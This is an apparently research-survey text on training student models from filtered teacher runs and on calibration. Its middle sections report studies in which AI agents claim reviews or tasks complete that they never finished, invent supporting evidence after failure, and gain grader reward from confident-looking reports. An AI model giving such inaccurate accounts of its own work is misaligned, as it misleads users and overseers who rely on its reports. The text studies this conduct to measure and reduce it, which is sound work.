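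They tested the resulting students on 12 combinations of a base model and a benchmark. A score of 0 means no improvement over the base model, and 100 means matching the developer's instruction-tuned version. The students averaged 5.80 before training, 26.13 with the outcome filter alone, 30.66 with the behaviour filter alone and 53.29 with both. A single combination can move the average by more than 8 points, so the difference between the two single filters means little. The gain from using both is much larger, although over half of it comes from one benchmark, which tests how well models call software functions.

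No student was trained on unfiltered runs, so the experiment can't show how much either filter helps by itself. It does suggest that a good result is not enough to make a run worth imitating. The outcome filter also removed most runs on difficult mathematics, because few of them improved the model. The student trained on runs that passed both filters scored zero on AIME 2025.

### Filtering in mathematics

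Jiang and colleagues tested filtering in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher could see the solution. Without a filter, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 36.34% on five mathematics tests. Keeping only correct attempts, with one attempt per problem, lowered the average to 35.66%, presumably because training then excluded every problem the student failed. With eight attempts per problem, enough problems had at least one correct attempt to raise the average to 36.68%.

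Generating eight attempts per problem made training take much more compute. When the researchers fixed the total number of attempts, so that more attempts per problem meant fewer problems, filtering slightly lowered the 4-billion-parameter student's average. But it raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average from 47.2% to 49.4% with eight attempts per problem. In this kind of training, the teacher corrects the student token by token, so a failed attempt can still yield useful corrections. The results may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student imitates the failed attempt without correction.

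Ai and colleagues had the teacher attempt each problem separately and varied how much weight training gave to the student's attempts at problems the teacher had failed. Some of these student attempts were correct. The student averaged 55.0% on three mathematics tests when they had full weight, 55.5% when they had none, 56.4% when they had a reduced weight, and 57.1% when the weight differed between attempts. Discarding the problems the teacher had failed was slightly better than treating them like the rest, but worse than keeping them at a lower weight.

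Two projects from 2025 suggest that correctness filters can matter little when a strong teacher writes long reasoning traces. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues) reports more than 1,000 experiments on training data for reasoning models, which found no significant gain from the answer filters tried. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) describes fine-tuning a model on 1,000 traces chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Only a little over half had correct answers, yet the model improved greatly at competition mathematics. The *s1* tests compared ways of choosing questions, so they don't show whether 1,000 correct traces would have worked better.

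### Using failures to produce successes

Failures can also help a developer generate new successes. For each of the 832 tasks that Kimi-K2.6 had failed five times, Lv and colleagues had an agent read the failed runs, the test results and the correct patch, then write general advice on how to investigate that kind of problem. Another model rejected advice that revealed the patch. Kimi-K2.6 then made five more attempts with the advice, and the researchers removed the advice before training the student.

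Attempts with general advice solved 218 of the 832 tasks, compared with 119 for five more attempts without help. Attempts with hints about the specific bug solved 352, but those runs were less useful for training. A 4-billion-parameter student solved 59.6% of SWE-bench Verified problems after ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Adding the unaided successes raised this to 63.0%, adding the hinted ones raised it to 63.8%, and adding those from general advice raised it to 66.2%. For a 9-billion-parameter student, general advice was only 0.8 points better than additional unaided attempts, a difference of four problems out of 500.

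All the added runs are successes, so the student still sees no failures. The runs also come from a teacher that had advice the student won't have. Some of the reasoning still refers to that advice after it has been removed, much like the "ground truth" phrase in the diagnosis study by Singh and colleagues. When Lv and colleagues rewrote the reasoning to remove these references, the student solved fewer problems, so they kept the references. They did not measure whether the student then cited advice it had never received.

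### Recovering from the student's own mistakes

A student that imitates a teacher learns what to do in situations the teacher reached, but its own mistakes can take it into others. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell proved that errors can compound as a result. If the student departs from the teacher with probability ε per step in the teacher's situations, its total extra loss relative to the teacher over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra loss.

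Suppose a student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it spends an average of about 37 steps off course. If it recovers from each mistake in five steps, the median for successful recoveries in the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the average falls to about five.

The success filter makes the problem worse by removing situations from which the teacher never recovered. But restoring the failed runs doesn't solve it, because they show the teacher failing to recover and may not contain the student's typical mistakes. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the student act, recording what the teacher would do in each situation the student reaches, and adding those records to the training data. On-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models.

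Jiang and colleagues argue that scoring the student's attempt token by token is still a poor way to teach it to recover from mistakes. Suppose the student has wrongly written that Weng earned 600 dollars. A good teacher may favour the word "Wait" next, and training makes the student more likely to write it. But the next word in the stored attempt continues the wrong solution, so the teacher may favour "Wait" again at the following position. The student is repeatedly trained to start a correction but never to finish one.

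To address this, Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the whole attempt and train the student along the rewritten version. This raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average to 37.70%, compared with 36.68% for the best filtered version, in about an eighth of the time. The teacher gave 6% to 8% of its probability to words associated with corrections in the student's original attempts, but less than 2% in the rewritten ones. Jiang and colleagues caution that such words also occur in sound reasoning, so this drop doesn't confirm their explanation. It does raise the possibility that students trained on rewritten attempts will express less doubt, which the paper did not test.

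### Loss of variety

Training on successes can also leave a student with fewer ways to approach a problem. Suppose one student answers each of two questions correctly in half its attempts, while another always gets the first right and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. Both are right 50% of the time. With four attempts per question, the first student has a 94% chance of solving each question at least once, while the second still solves only one. The second student is also badly overconfident, because it gives every answer a probability of nearly 100% and half are wrong.

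A student that exactly matched the distribution of success-filtered data would not have this problem, since filtering doesn't change the relative frequencies of the passing solutions to a question. But real training sets contain only a few solutions per question, and training usually goes through them several times. The loss on a single stored solution is lowest when the student gives it a probability of 1, even if many other solutions are just as good.

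Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) examined this effect in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. As they fine-tuned a model for longer on mathematics solutions, its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts fell. Unlike the comparisons of filtered data above, this study examined confidence directly, through the probabilities the model gave to its answers, and traced the decline to overconfidence. The training solutions were gold examples, so discarding failures did not cause the decline. A modified loss that put less weight on solutions to which the model already gave high probability reduced the problem.

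Penalizing failed attempts seems to preserve more variety than rewarding successful ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu, Xia and colleagues split reinforcement learning into two parts, rewarding correct attempts and penalizing wrong ones, and tested each alone. Rewarding correct attempts improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Penalizing wrong attempts improved results across the whole range, from one attempt to 256, and often matched standard methods that do both.

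Penalizing a wrong step and rewarding a correct one can have different effects on the other correct steps. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three next steps, and only the first is wrong. If training lowers the first to 20% and keeps the ratio between the other two, they rise to 48% and 32%. If training instead raises the second to 60% and keeps the ratio between the other two, the third falls to about 11%, although it is also correct. Zhu and colleagues tracked the spread of the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy, but a wider spread does not mean that the model is well calibrated.

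The programming and mathematics comparisons also show some narrowing. In Lv and colleagues' study, ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the smaller student's single-attempt success rate from 54.0% to 59.6%, but its five-attempt success rate rose only from 72.0% to 73.0%. On problems in other programming languages, however, its five-attempt success rate rose by 9 points. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with a fixed number of attempts, choosing correct attempts from groups of four raised the 8-billion-parameter student's average accuracy from 47.2% to 49.5%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 72.5% to 69.5%, possibly because it had trained on fewer problems.

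By contrast, Slinko and colleagues' student models solved more problems over seven attempts when trained on successes alone than when they also imitated unmasked failures. Imitating failed runs therefore does not reliably preserve variety. A developer who discards failed runs can keep several different solutions to each question, as Yuan and colleagues did, and stop training when the share of problems solved over many attempts begins to fall.

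## How agents come to report success they did not achieve

An agent normally ends a run by telling the user what it has done. A developer who discards failed runs also discards every report that followed a failure, so a model trained on the remaining runs may learn to claim success it has not achieved.

Suppose a teacher attempts 1,000 programming tasks. It completes 600 and correctly reports each one as done. It also reports 300 of its 400 failures as done, and admits that it could not finish the other 100. The success filter removes all 400 failures, so every remaining run ends with a true report of success. The student learns to end its runs the same way, so it reports success even when it fails.

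Training data without failures don't determine what the student model writes after a failure. The student could learn to report success only when the record of the run shows it, or to report success whenever the work stops, and both habits fit the data equally well. For example, reports of success often quote real results, such as "12 of 12 tests pass". After a run in which three tests fail, a student that learned to copy the count from the test output would write "9 of 12", while one that learned only to end with a claim of success would write that all the tests pass.

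Adding the failed runs back to the training data would not be enough. The teacher claimed success in 300 of its 400 failed runs, so a student that copied all 1,000 runs perfectly would still claim success after 75% of its failures. The student needs the 100 runs in which the teacher admitted failure, but the filter discards them along with the 300 false reports.

### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune three copies of one model on runs by the same teacher. The first copy would get only successes. The second would get the same successes plus failed runs that end in an accurate report, and the third would get those failed runs with the reports the teacher actually wrote. The researchers would then count how often each copy claims success on tasks that all three fail. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy should make more false reports than the second,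 and more than the original model.

A brief search of the literature found no such test. Yang and colleagues trained student models on failed runs by terminal agents, but they measured how many tasks the models solved, not what the models reported after failing.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) compares filtering with a method that also learns from bad runs, but it studies rule-breaking rather than false reports of success. On tasks from a simulated airline, 95% to 99% of the successful runs broke no rule, since a forbidden change to the database often made the task fail. A second filter for rule-breaking therefore added little to the success filter, and most of the information about rule-breaking was in the failures. False reports of success are a more extreme case, because they can't occur in runs that a reliable verifier has passed.

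### How researchers check a report against the record

The most detailed evidence on false reports comes from tasks in which agents review files. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave 12 models such tasks, including auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). All the files in a task fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so a lack of room could not explain an unread file. The prompts also asked the agent to report the scope of its review.

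To find out which files an agent had read, the researchers counted a file as touched if the output of a tool the agent used included at least one line that appeared nowhere else in the collection. Seeing only the file's name did not count. Reading by subagents, helpers to which an agent can hand part of the work, did count. The rule is lenient because an agent that saw one such line of a long file got credit for the whole file.

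Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files. It counted the report as an overclaim if the report explicitly claimed a full reading, at least one file covered by that claim was untouched, and no stated qualification excused the gap. This check doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions or judging the quality of its review.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended in a misleading report: 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review, and 27.5% did not mention the untouched files. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

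The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection and recorded every line an agent would need to read to find them, so they could check whether an unread file contained any of those lines.

| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
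| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects even more often, probably in part because agents admitted gaps more often when reviewing proofs, where defects were hard to find. But they did warn their users that the review was incomplete.

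The table also shows a weakness in the hypothesis as stated above. Agents that overclaimed still found 42% of the planted defects. A success filter that tested only whether the agent had found a defect would pass the reports from those successful runs, including the false claim to have read everything. A student trained on them may therefore imitate some false reports directly, without having to generalize from true ones.

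Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. A habit of ending with a claim of completeness, regardless of the work done, would produce this pattern. The habit is not universal, because agents admitted the gap in about a fifth of the incomplete reviews. When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, the agents touched every file more often. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

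These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### False reports in other kinds of work

In 26% of the 1,184 failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed results or completion and supported the claim with fake evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where recovery became impossible, so it was mostly a response to failure and not its cause. This only partly fits the hypothesis. A student trained only on successful runs might well claim success when it ran out of options, but it would not have learned to invent evidence from runs that were honest.

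In ordinary use, agents often do real work but report it inaccurately. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what the record established. The researchers also analysed 339 such claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. That share may not hold for false claims that nobody noticed.

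In one of the admitted cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for. Because the tests had passed, a filter that relied on them would have kept the run and its false report.

A developer could make the filter check the report too. When Yang, He and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those that people had marked. A detector that followed the researchers' list of typical errors and compared each claim with the record caught 87%, with fewer false alarms. The researchers caution that training a model against an imperfect detector may teach it to evade detection.

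Agents make fewer false claims in some settings. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. An agent ends an attempt by calling a function, where it fills in a field for whether the task succeeded. A hidden verifier then inspects the physical result without telling the agent. The table below covers the failed attempts by three combinations of a model and the agent program that runs it.

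| Model and agent program | Failed attempts | Reported failure | Claimed success | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 | 14 (70.0%) | 3 (15.0%) | 3 (15.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own program | 38 | 14 (36.8%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (28.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 (29.3%) | 11 (26.8%) | 18 (43.9%) |

Every attempt that ended without a claim had reached a limit on time or tool calls. Excluding those attempts, GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of 17 failures (18%), and Claude Opus 5 in about 48% with either program. Agents may report failure more easily when asked for a yes or no than when asked for a free-form summary, but the robot tasks differ from file reviews in too many other ways to show this.

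*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The figure covers only agents that explicitly signal completion. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared themselves finished after very little exploration.

These figures measure different things. *CodeActionBench* and Advani compare an agent's claim with the actual state of the task, so their figures can include honest mistakes, such as when an agent checks its work, finds nothing wrong and reports success, but a hidden test then fails. Smyth and colleagues compare the claim with the agent's own record, so they count only false statements that the agent had the information to avoid.

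Developers have begun to report the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. They add that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

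Anthropic describes its model Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false when they appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. This finding doesn't show how often the model falsely reports success without being told to.

### Other explanations for false reports

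The agents in these studies run on finished models, whose developers usually combine several kinds of training, so the rates of false reports can't show which kind is responsible. Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause, but they suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion and describe two ways this could happen.

One cause of false success reports is reinforcement learning with a grader that can't distinguish finished work from a convincing summary. This training often gives a whole attempt a single score, so a high score also rewards whatever the agent wrote in its report. If the grader relies on that report, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have done everything. A grader that prefers confident wording would widen the difference. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions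 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Yang, He and colleagues describe a related case in which a model learning to simulate the outputs of an agent's tools began adding assurances of success to them. This raised the model's scores from a judge but did not make the simulation more accurate.

A reliable test would remove the reward for false reports, but a failed attempt would still score 0 whether or not the agent admitted the failure. Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI addressed false claims like o3's by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. They tested three GPT-5.6 models released after this change, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. Perhaps the training taught models to recognize impossible tasks but not to admit that they had left a long, feasible one unfinished.

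The other possibility Smyth and colleagues raise is that training tasks are too easy. If a model always does the work it reports during training, a model that has learned only to claim completion will look the same as one that has learned to complete its work, until it meets a long or tedious task. They also cite experiments in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even when they had room to continue.

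This explanation closely resembles the success-filter hypothesis. Easy tasks produce few failures, and a success filter removes failures from the training data, so in both cases the model never trains on a run in which claiming success would be wrong. The remedies differ because harder tasks would supply the missing failures in reinforcement learning, but a success filter would discard them. Advani's finding that false claims were more common on easier tasks counts against the idea that agents claim success mainly when the real work takes too much effort.

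A third explanation is that agents get little feedback about the user's real goal. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), an agent managed orders and staff in business software by writing its own code. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. In one task, it was allowed to order only from American suppliers. It selected suppliers whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern", although the database recorded each supplier's country. The code ran without an error message, so the agent got no signal that it had broken the rule.

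Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on programming tasks teaches models to consider a task complete once the code runs, because errors in code produce clear signals while mistakes about the real goal often produce none. They did not test this, and they give no exact rate of false reports. Missing feedback can explain why an agent fails to notice an error, but not why it claims to have read a file it never opened.

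Developers could separate some of these causes by measuring, before and after each stage of training, how often the model falsely reports success. If the rate rose after fine-tuning on filtered runs, before any reinforcement learning, that would suggest the imitated examples were the cause, whereas a rise only after a grader began scoring the reports would suggest it was the grader.

### Learning to check work from the student's own attempts

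An agent can report its results accurately only if it notices its mistakes. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten agents notice their mistakes. For each run, they rebuilt the state of the computer at the point where the agent first had a complete solution, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with what the agent's own checks had found.

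The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases, but they detected only 61% of the wrong ones. When an agent's check flagged an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. When the agent found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time, so an agent that honestly reported success after a clean check of its first solution would have been wrong almost half the time.

Agents repaired about 49% of the errors they detected. On these averages, out of 100 wrong first solutions, an agent would detect 61 and miss the other 39. Of the 61, it would repair 30 and fail to repair 31. The 31 detected but unrepaired errors matter most for honest reporting, because the agent's own record contained a warning that something was wrong. Luo and colleagues did not measure what the agents told users in these cases.

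To improve checking, the researchers had each student model work on a task until it had a complete solution, right or wrong. A stronger teacher model, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same session, with instructions to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. The researchers kept only the runs whose final solution passed the official test, and deleted the teacher's instructions from them. They trained the student on the teacher's part of each run. The student's own part stayed in the context but did not count toward the loss, as in step masking.

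The method worked better than imitating the teacher's runs from start to finish. On a version of Terminal-Bench, a 9-billion-parameter student solved 26.6% of tasks before training, 27.7% after imitating complete runs and 36.3% after learning from the continuations. Both training sets covered the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the training did not target, imitating complete runs lowered this student's score from 62.0% to 36.1%, while learning from the continuations lowered it only to 59.8%.

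Part of the benefit probably came from the student practising on its own mistakes. In a separate comparison, the same teacher continued from attempts by different models. The 9-billion-parameter student then solved 33.3% of tasks when the attempts were its own and 29.2% when they were the teacher's.

These runs show the student how to inspect a solution, what to do when a check finds an error, and when to stop. But the filter keeps only runs that end well, so the teacher repairs every real error it finds in this data. A student could learn to expect repairs to work, although they worked only about half the time for the agents in the first part of the study. The training data also contain no run in which the teacher finds an error, fails to repair it and tells the user what is still broken.

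A developer could supply such endings by keeping some failed continuations whose final reports correctly describe the remaining problem. For these runs, the verifier would have to check the report against the record and the official test instead of requiring the task to succeed. Luo and colleagues did not train on such runs, and they measured their students' success at solving tasks without measuring whether the students' reports were true.

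## Checking whether the student has become overconfident

If a student states higher confidence or hedges less after training on filtered successes, the filter may not have made it overconfident. The student may also have become more accurate, and fine-tuning on any text from the same teacher might have changed its tone in the same way. To isolate the filter's effect, a developer has to train other students that differ only in their data.

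### Students that differ only in the filter

The developer trains three copies of one model using a single pool of attempts by one teacher. The first copy gets only the successes, the second gets every attempt, and the third gets as many attempts as the first, drawn at random from the whole pool. The random sample is necessary because filtering also shrinks the data. If 6,000 of 10,000 attempts pass, a student trained on all 10,000 might differ from one trained on the 6,000 successes simply because it had more training data.

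The results in the table are invented. The last column is average stated confidence minus accuracy, which *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls the overconfidence gap.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Successes only | 88% | 58% | 30 points |
| Random sample of the same size | 80% | 54% | 26 points |
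| All attempts | 82% | 57% | 25 points |

The gap rose by 5 points in the student trained on the filtered outputs and by 1 point in the student trained on the random sample, so the filter's estimated effect is 4 points. Without the second student, the developer would attribute all 5 points to the filter. With 1,000 test questions, the difference between the two students' gaps has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their errors are independent, so the 4 points could still be chance. Testing both students on the same questions usually reduces this noise. The developer should also repeat each training run a few times, since two runs on the same data can produce different students.

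The filter also changes which questions appear in the data and how long the traces are. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares a model trained on 1,000 traces with one trained on only the 421 that were correct. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the correct-only set, because the filter mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and the other scored 43.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. *Hint Tuning* concludes that incorrect traces still teach useful reasoning, but the full set was also more than twice as large and had more hard problems.

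To match the question mix, the developer can limit both sets to questions that the teacher sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. If the teacher solved a question in three of four attempts, the filtered set gets two of the three correct traces and the random set gets two drawn from all four. Each question then contributes the same number of traces to both sets, and the developer can choose traces of similar length. This comparison leaves out questions that the teacher always failed, so it can't measure the effect of removing them, which a real filter does. The developer also needs the unmatched comparison for that reason. If the filter widens the gap only in the unmatched comparison, the likely cause is the question mix or the trace length, and adding correct answers to hard questions might fix it without adding any failed traces.

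*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) fine-tuned a student model, Llama 3.1 8B, on correct traces, on incorrect traces and on both together. Training on correct traces gave the highest accuracy, but the comparison did not cover confidence.

The test should include questions that the students fail, since complete certainty is justified on a question that a student always gets right. The developer should choose these questions in advance, for example by picking ones that the original model usually fails. Looking only at the answers a student got wrong would make any student seem overconfident. Of every 100 answers that a perfectly calibrated student gives at 70% confidence, 30 are wrong, and its confidence in those 30 is still 70%.

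The test also needs questions that can't be answered, such as the babysitting problem with Weng's hourly wage removed. Any dollar amount is then a guess, so a student that states 90% confidence in one is clearly overconfident.

Every student must state its confidence at the same point, either before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates how likely its answer is to be right. If a student solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, it should state 60% before each attempt. After reasoning, it might reasonably state 90% if the derivation was clean and 20% if it was muddled. The way the prompt presents the answer may matter too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by showing a model the same answer either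 as its own earlier response or as part of the user's message, then asking how confident it is in the answer.

### A student weaker than its teacher

A student can become overconfident by copying the confidence of a more capable teacher, even if its training data include all of the teacher's failures. Suppose a calibrated teacher is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence on average. A student that learns to state the same confidence but is right only 55% of the time is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

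Zhang and colleagues express the same problem in symbols for a teacher with the solution in view. They write μ(x) for the student's chance of solving problem x, and μ_T(x, z) for the teacher's chance when it also sees some extra information z. If developers choose information that helps, then on average

μ_T(x, z) − μ(x) > 0

A student that copies the teacher's justified confidence is overconfident by this difference, which could reach 68 points for the small model that Kim and colleagues tested with and without the full solution. Zhang and colleagues call this effect selection bias, but they mean selecting what information the teacher sees, not selecting its successful attempts.

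A student's confidence can differ from its teacher's, and a weaker student may be either overconfident or underconfident. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) trained a student to match a teacher's probabilities on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The teacher gave its chosen answer a probability of 74.5% on average and was right 44.7% of the time. The student gave its chosen answer 48% on average and was right 26.6% of the time. Both were badly overconfident, the teacher by about 30 percentage points and the student by about 21. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that students of small teachers were overconfident, while students of larger teachers became underconfident on the predictions they were least sure of.

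The random sample in the comparison above helps with this problem, because the student trained on it copies the same teacher. A developer can also repeat the comparison with the original model as its own teacher. If the filter widens the gap only when the teacher is stronger, the filter and the difference in ability are probably acting together.

### Three metrics and 100 answers

The overconfidence gap is easy to interpret but can hide errors that cancel out. If a model is 20 points overconfident on half its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half, its gap is zero. Researchers therefore use other metrics.

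Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence. It takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A score of 0 is best.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and the result z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

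Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − z_i)²

Lower is again better. The third metric, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

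Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right. The table shows how it would score with three ways of stating its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every answer | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.8125 |

For the last row, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750. Counting ties as half gives 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.8125.

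The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence. A user with time to check 50 answers therefore has to pick them at random and will find about 20 of the 40 errors. With the model in the third row, the user can check the 50 answers at 0.3 and find 35 errors.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. In this example it equals the variance of the results, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a term that rewards separating good answers from bad. The first model's penalty is 0.35² = 0.1225. The third model's reward term is 0.3² = 0.09, because the accuracy of each of its groups differs from the average by 0.3.

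Real models can end up like the one in the second row. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) rescaled the confidence of programming models to fit their success rates. This greatly reduced their Brier scores, but the new confidence was hardly better than assigning every program the average pass rate. A developer who reported only the lower Brier score could make the rescaling look more useful than it was.

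ECE is unreliable in small samples. If a group contains only ten answers and the model's true accuracy on such answers is 60%, the measured accuracy will be off by about 12 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model will appear miscalibrated. AUROC is usually calculated across all questions together, so a model can score well by being confident about easy questions and doubtful about hard ones, even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the same question.

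Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was about 0.65 when they compared only answers to the same question, 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the pooled value, depending on the dataset. For the filter comparison, a developer should report both the pooled and same-question AUROC, since removing failures changes both the mix of questions and the answers to each one.

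### Stated confidence in recent models

Many models already state very high confidence before a developer trains them further. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three released models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) before training them further. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was mostly high even when the answer was wrong. A student that starts at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, so a small change in its average confidence does not mean that the filter is harmless.

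Confidence also responds too little to difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a penalty for poor calibration. The model's ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern on factual questions. They had Qwen3-14B answer 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, ten times each.

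| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Attempts with a usable confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 98.0% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 72.3% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 90.3% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 84.9% |

If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 91% on TriviaQA and 73% on SimpleQA-Verified, a drop of only about 18 points while accuracy fell by 66. The calibration figures can also mislead because the researchers could compute them only for attempts that gave a confidence number, and the last column shows that more than a quarter of attempts on NQ-open did not. If one student in a comparison omits the number more often when it is unsure, its remaining answers will make it look more confident than it is.

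Reasoning models do better in some respects. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right in five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.48 in the other models tested. But correlation doesn't measure whether confidence is too high overall, since a model that is always 30 points too confident would have a correlation of 1. The reasoning models also gave more precise numbers, with multiples of 5% making up 61.1% of their stated confidences, compared with 91.4% for the other models.

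*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence on programming tasks clustered on a few values for both right and wrong answers, even in models trained to be calibrated. With so many ties, how a metric treats them can change the result. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter version of AUROC that gives ties no credit. On that measure, the first two models in the 100-answer example score 0 instead of 0.5, and the third scores 0.66 instead of 0.81.

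### Measuring tone

A student's tone can change while its stated confidence stays the same, so the developer has to measure tone separately. The simplest way is to count uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens, using a list such as the ten words used by Kim and colleagues. The developer should count them separately in right and wrong answers, because the overall rate depends on accuracy. If a student hedged in 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% would lower its overall hedging rate from 26% to 18% without making its tone more confident.

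Expressions of doubt can also be a habit unrelated to whether the answer is wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to reason at length consistently made acknowledgements of uncertainty more common. These acknowledgements often did not predict whether the answer was right, but in other cases they were associated with wrong answers, so a reader could use them as a warning. If a student writes "wait" equally often in right and wrong answers, the reader loses no such warning when it stops.

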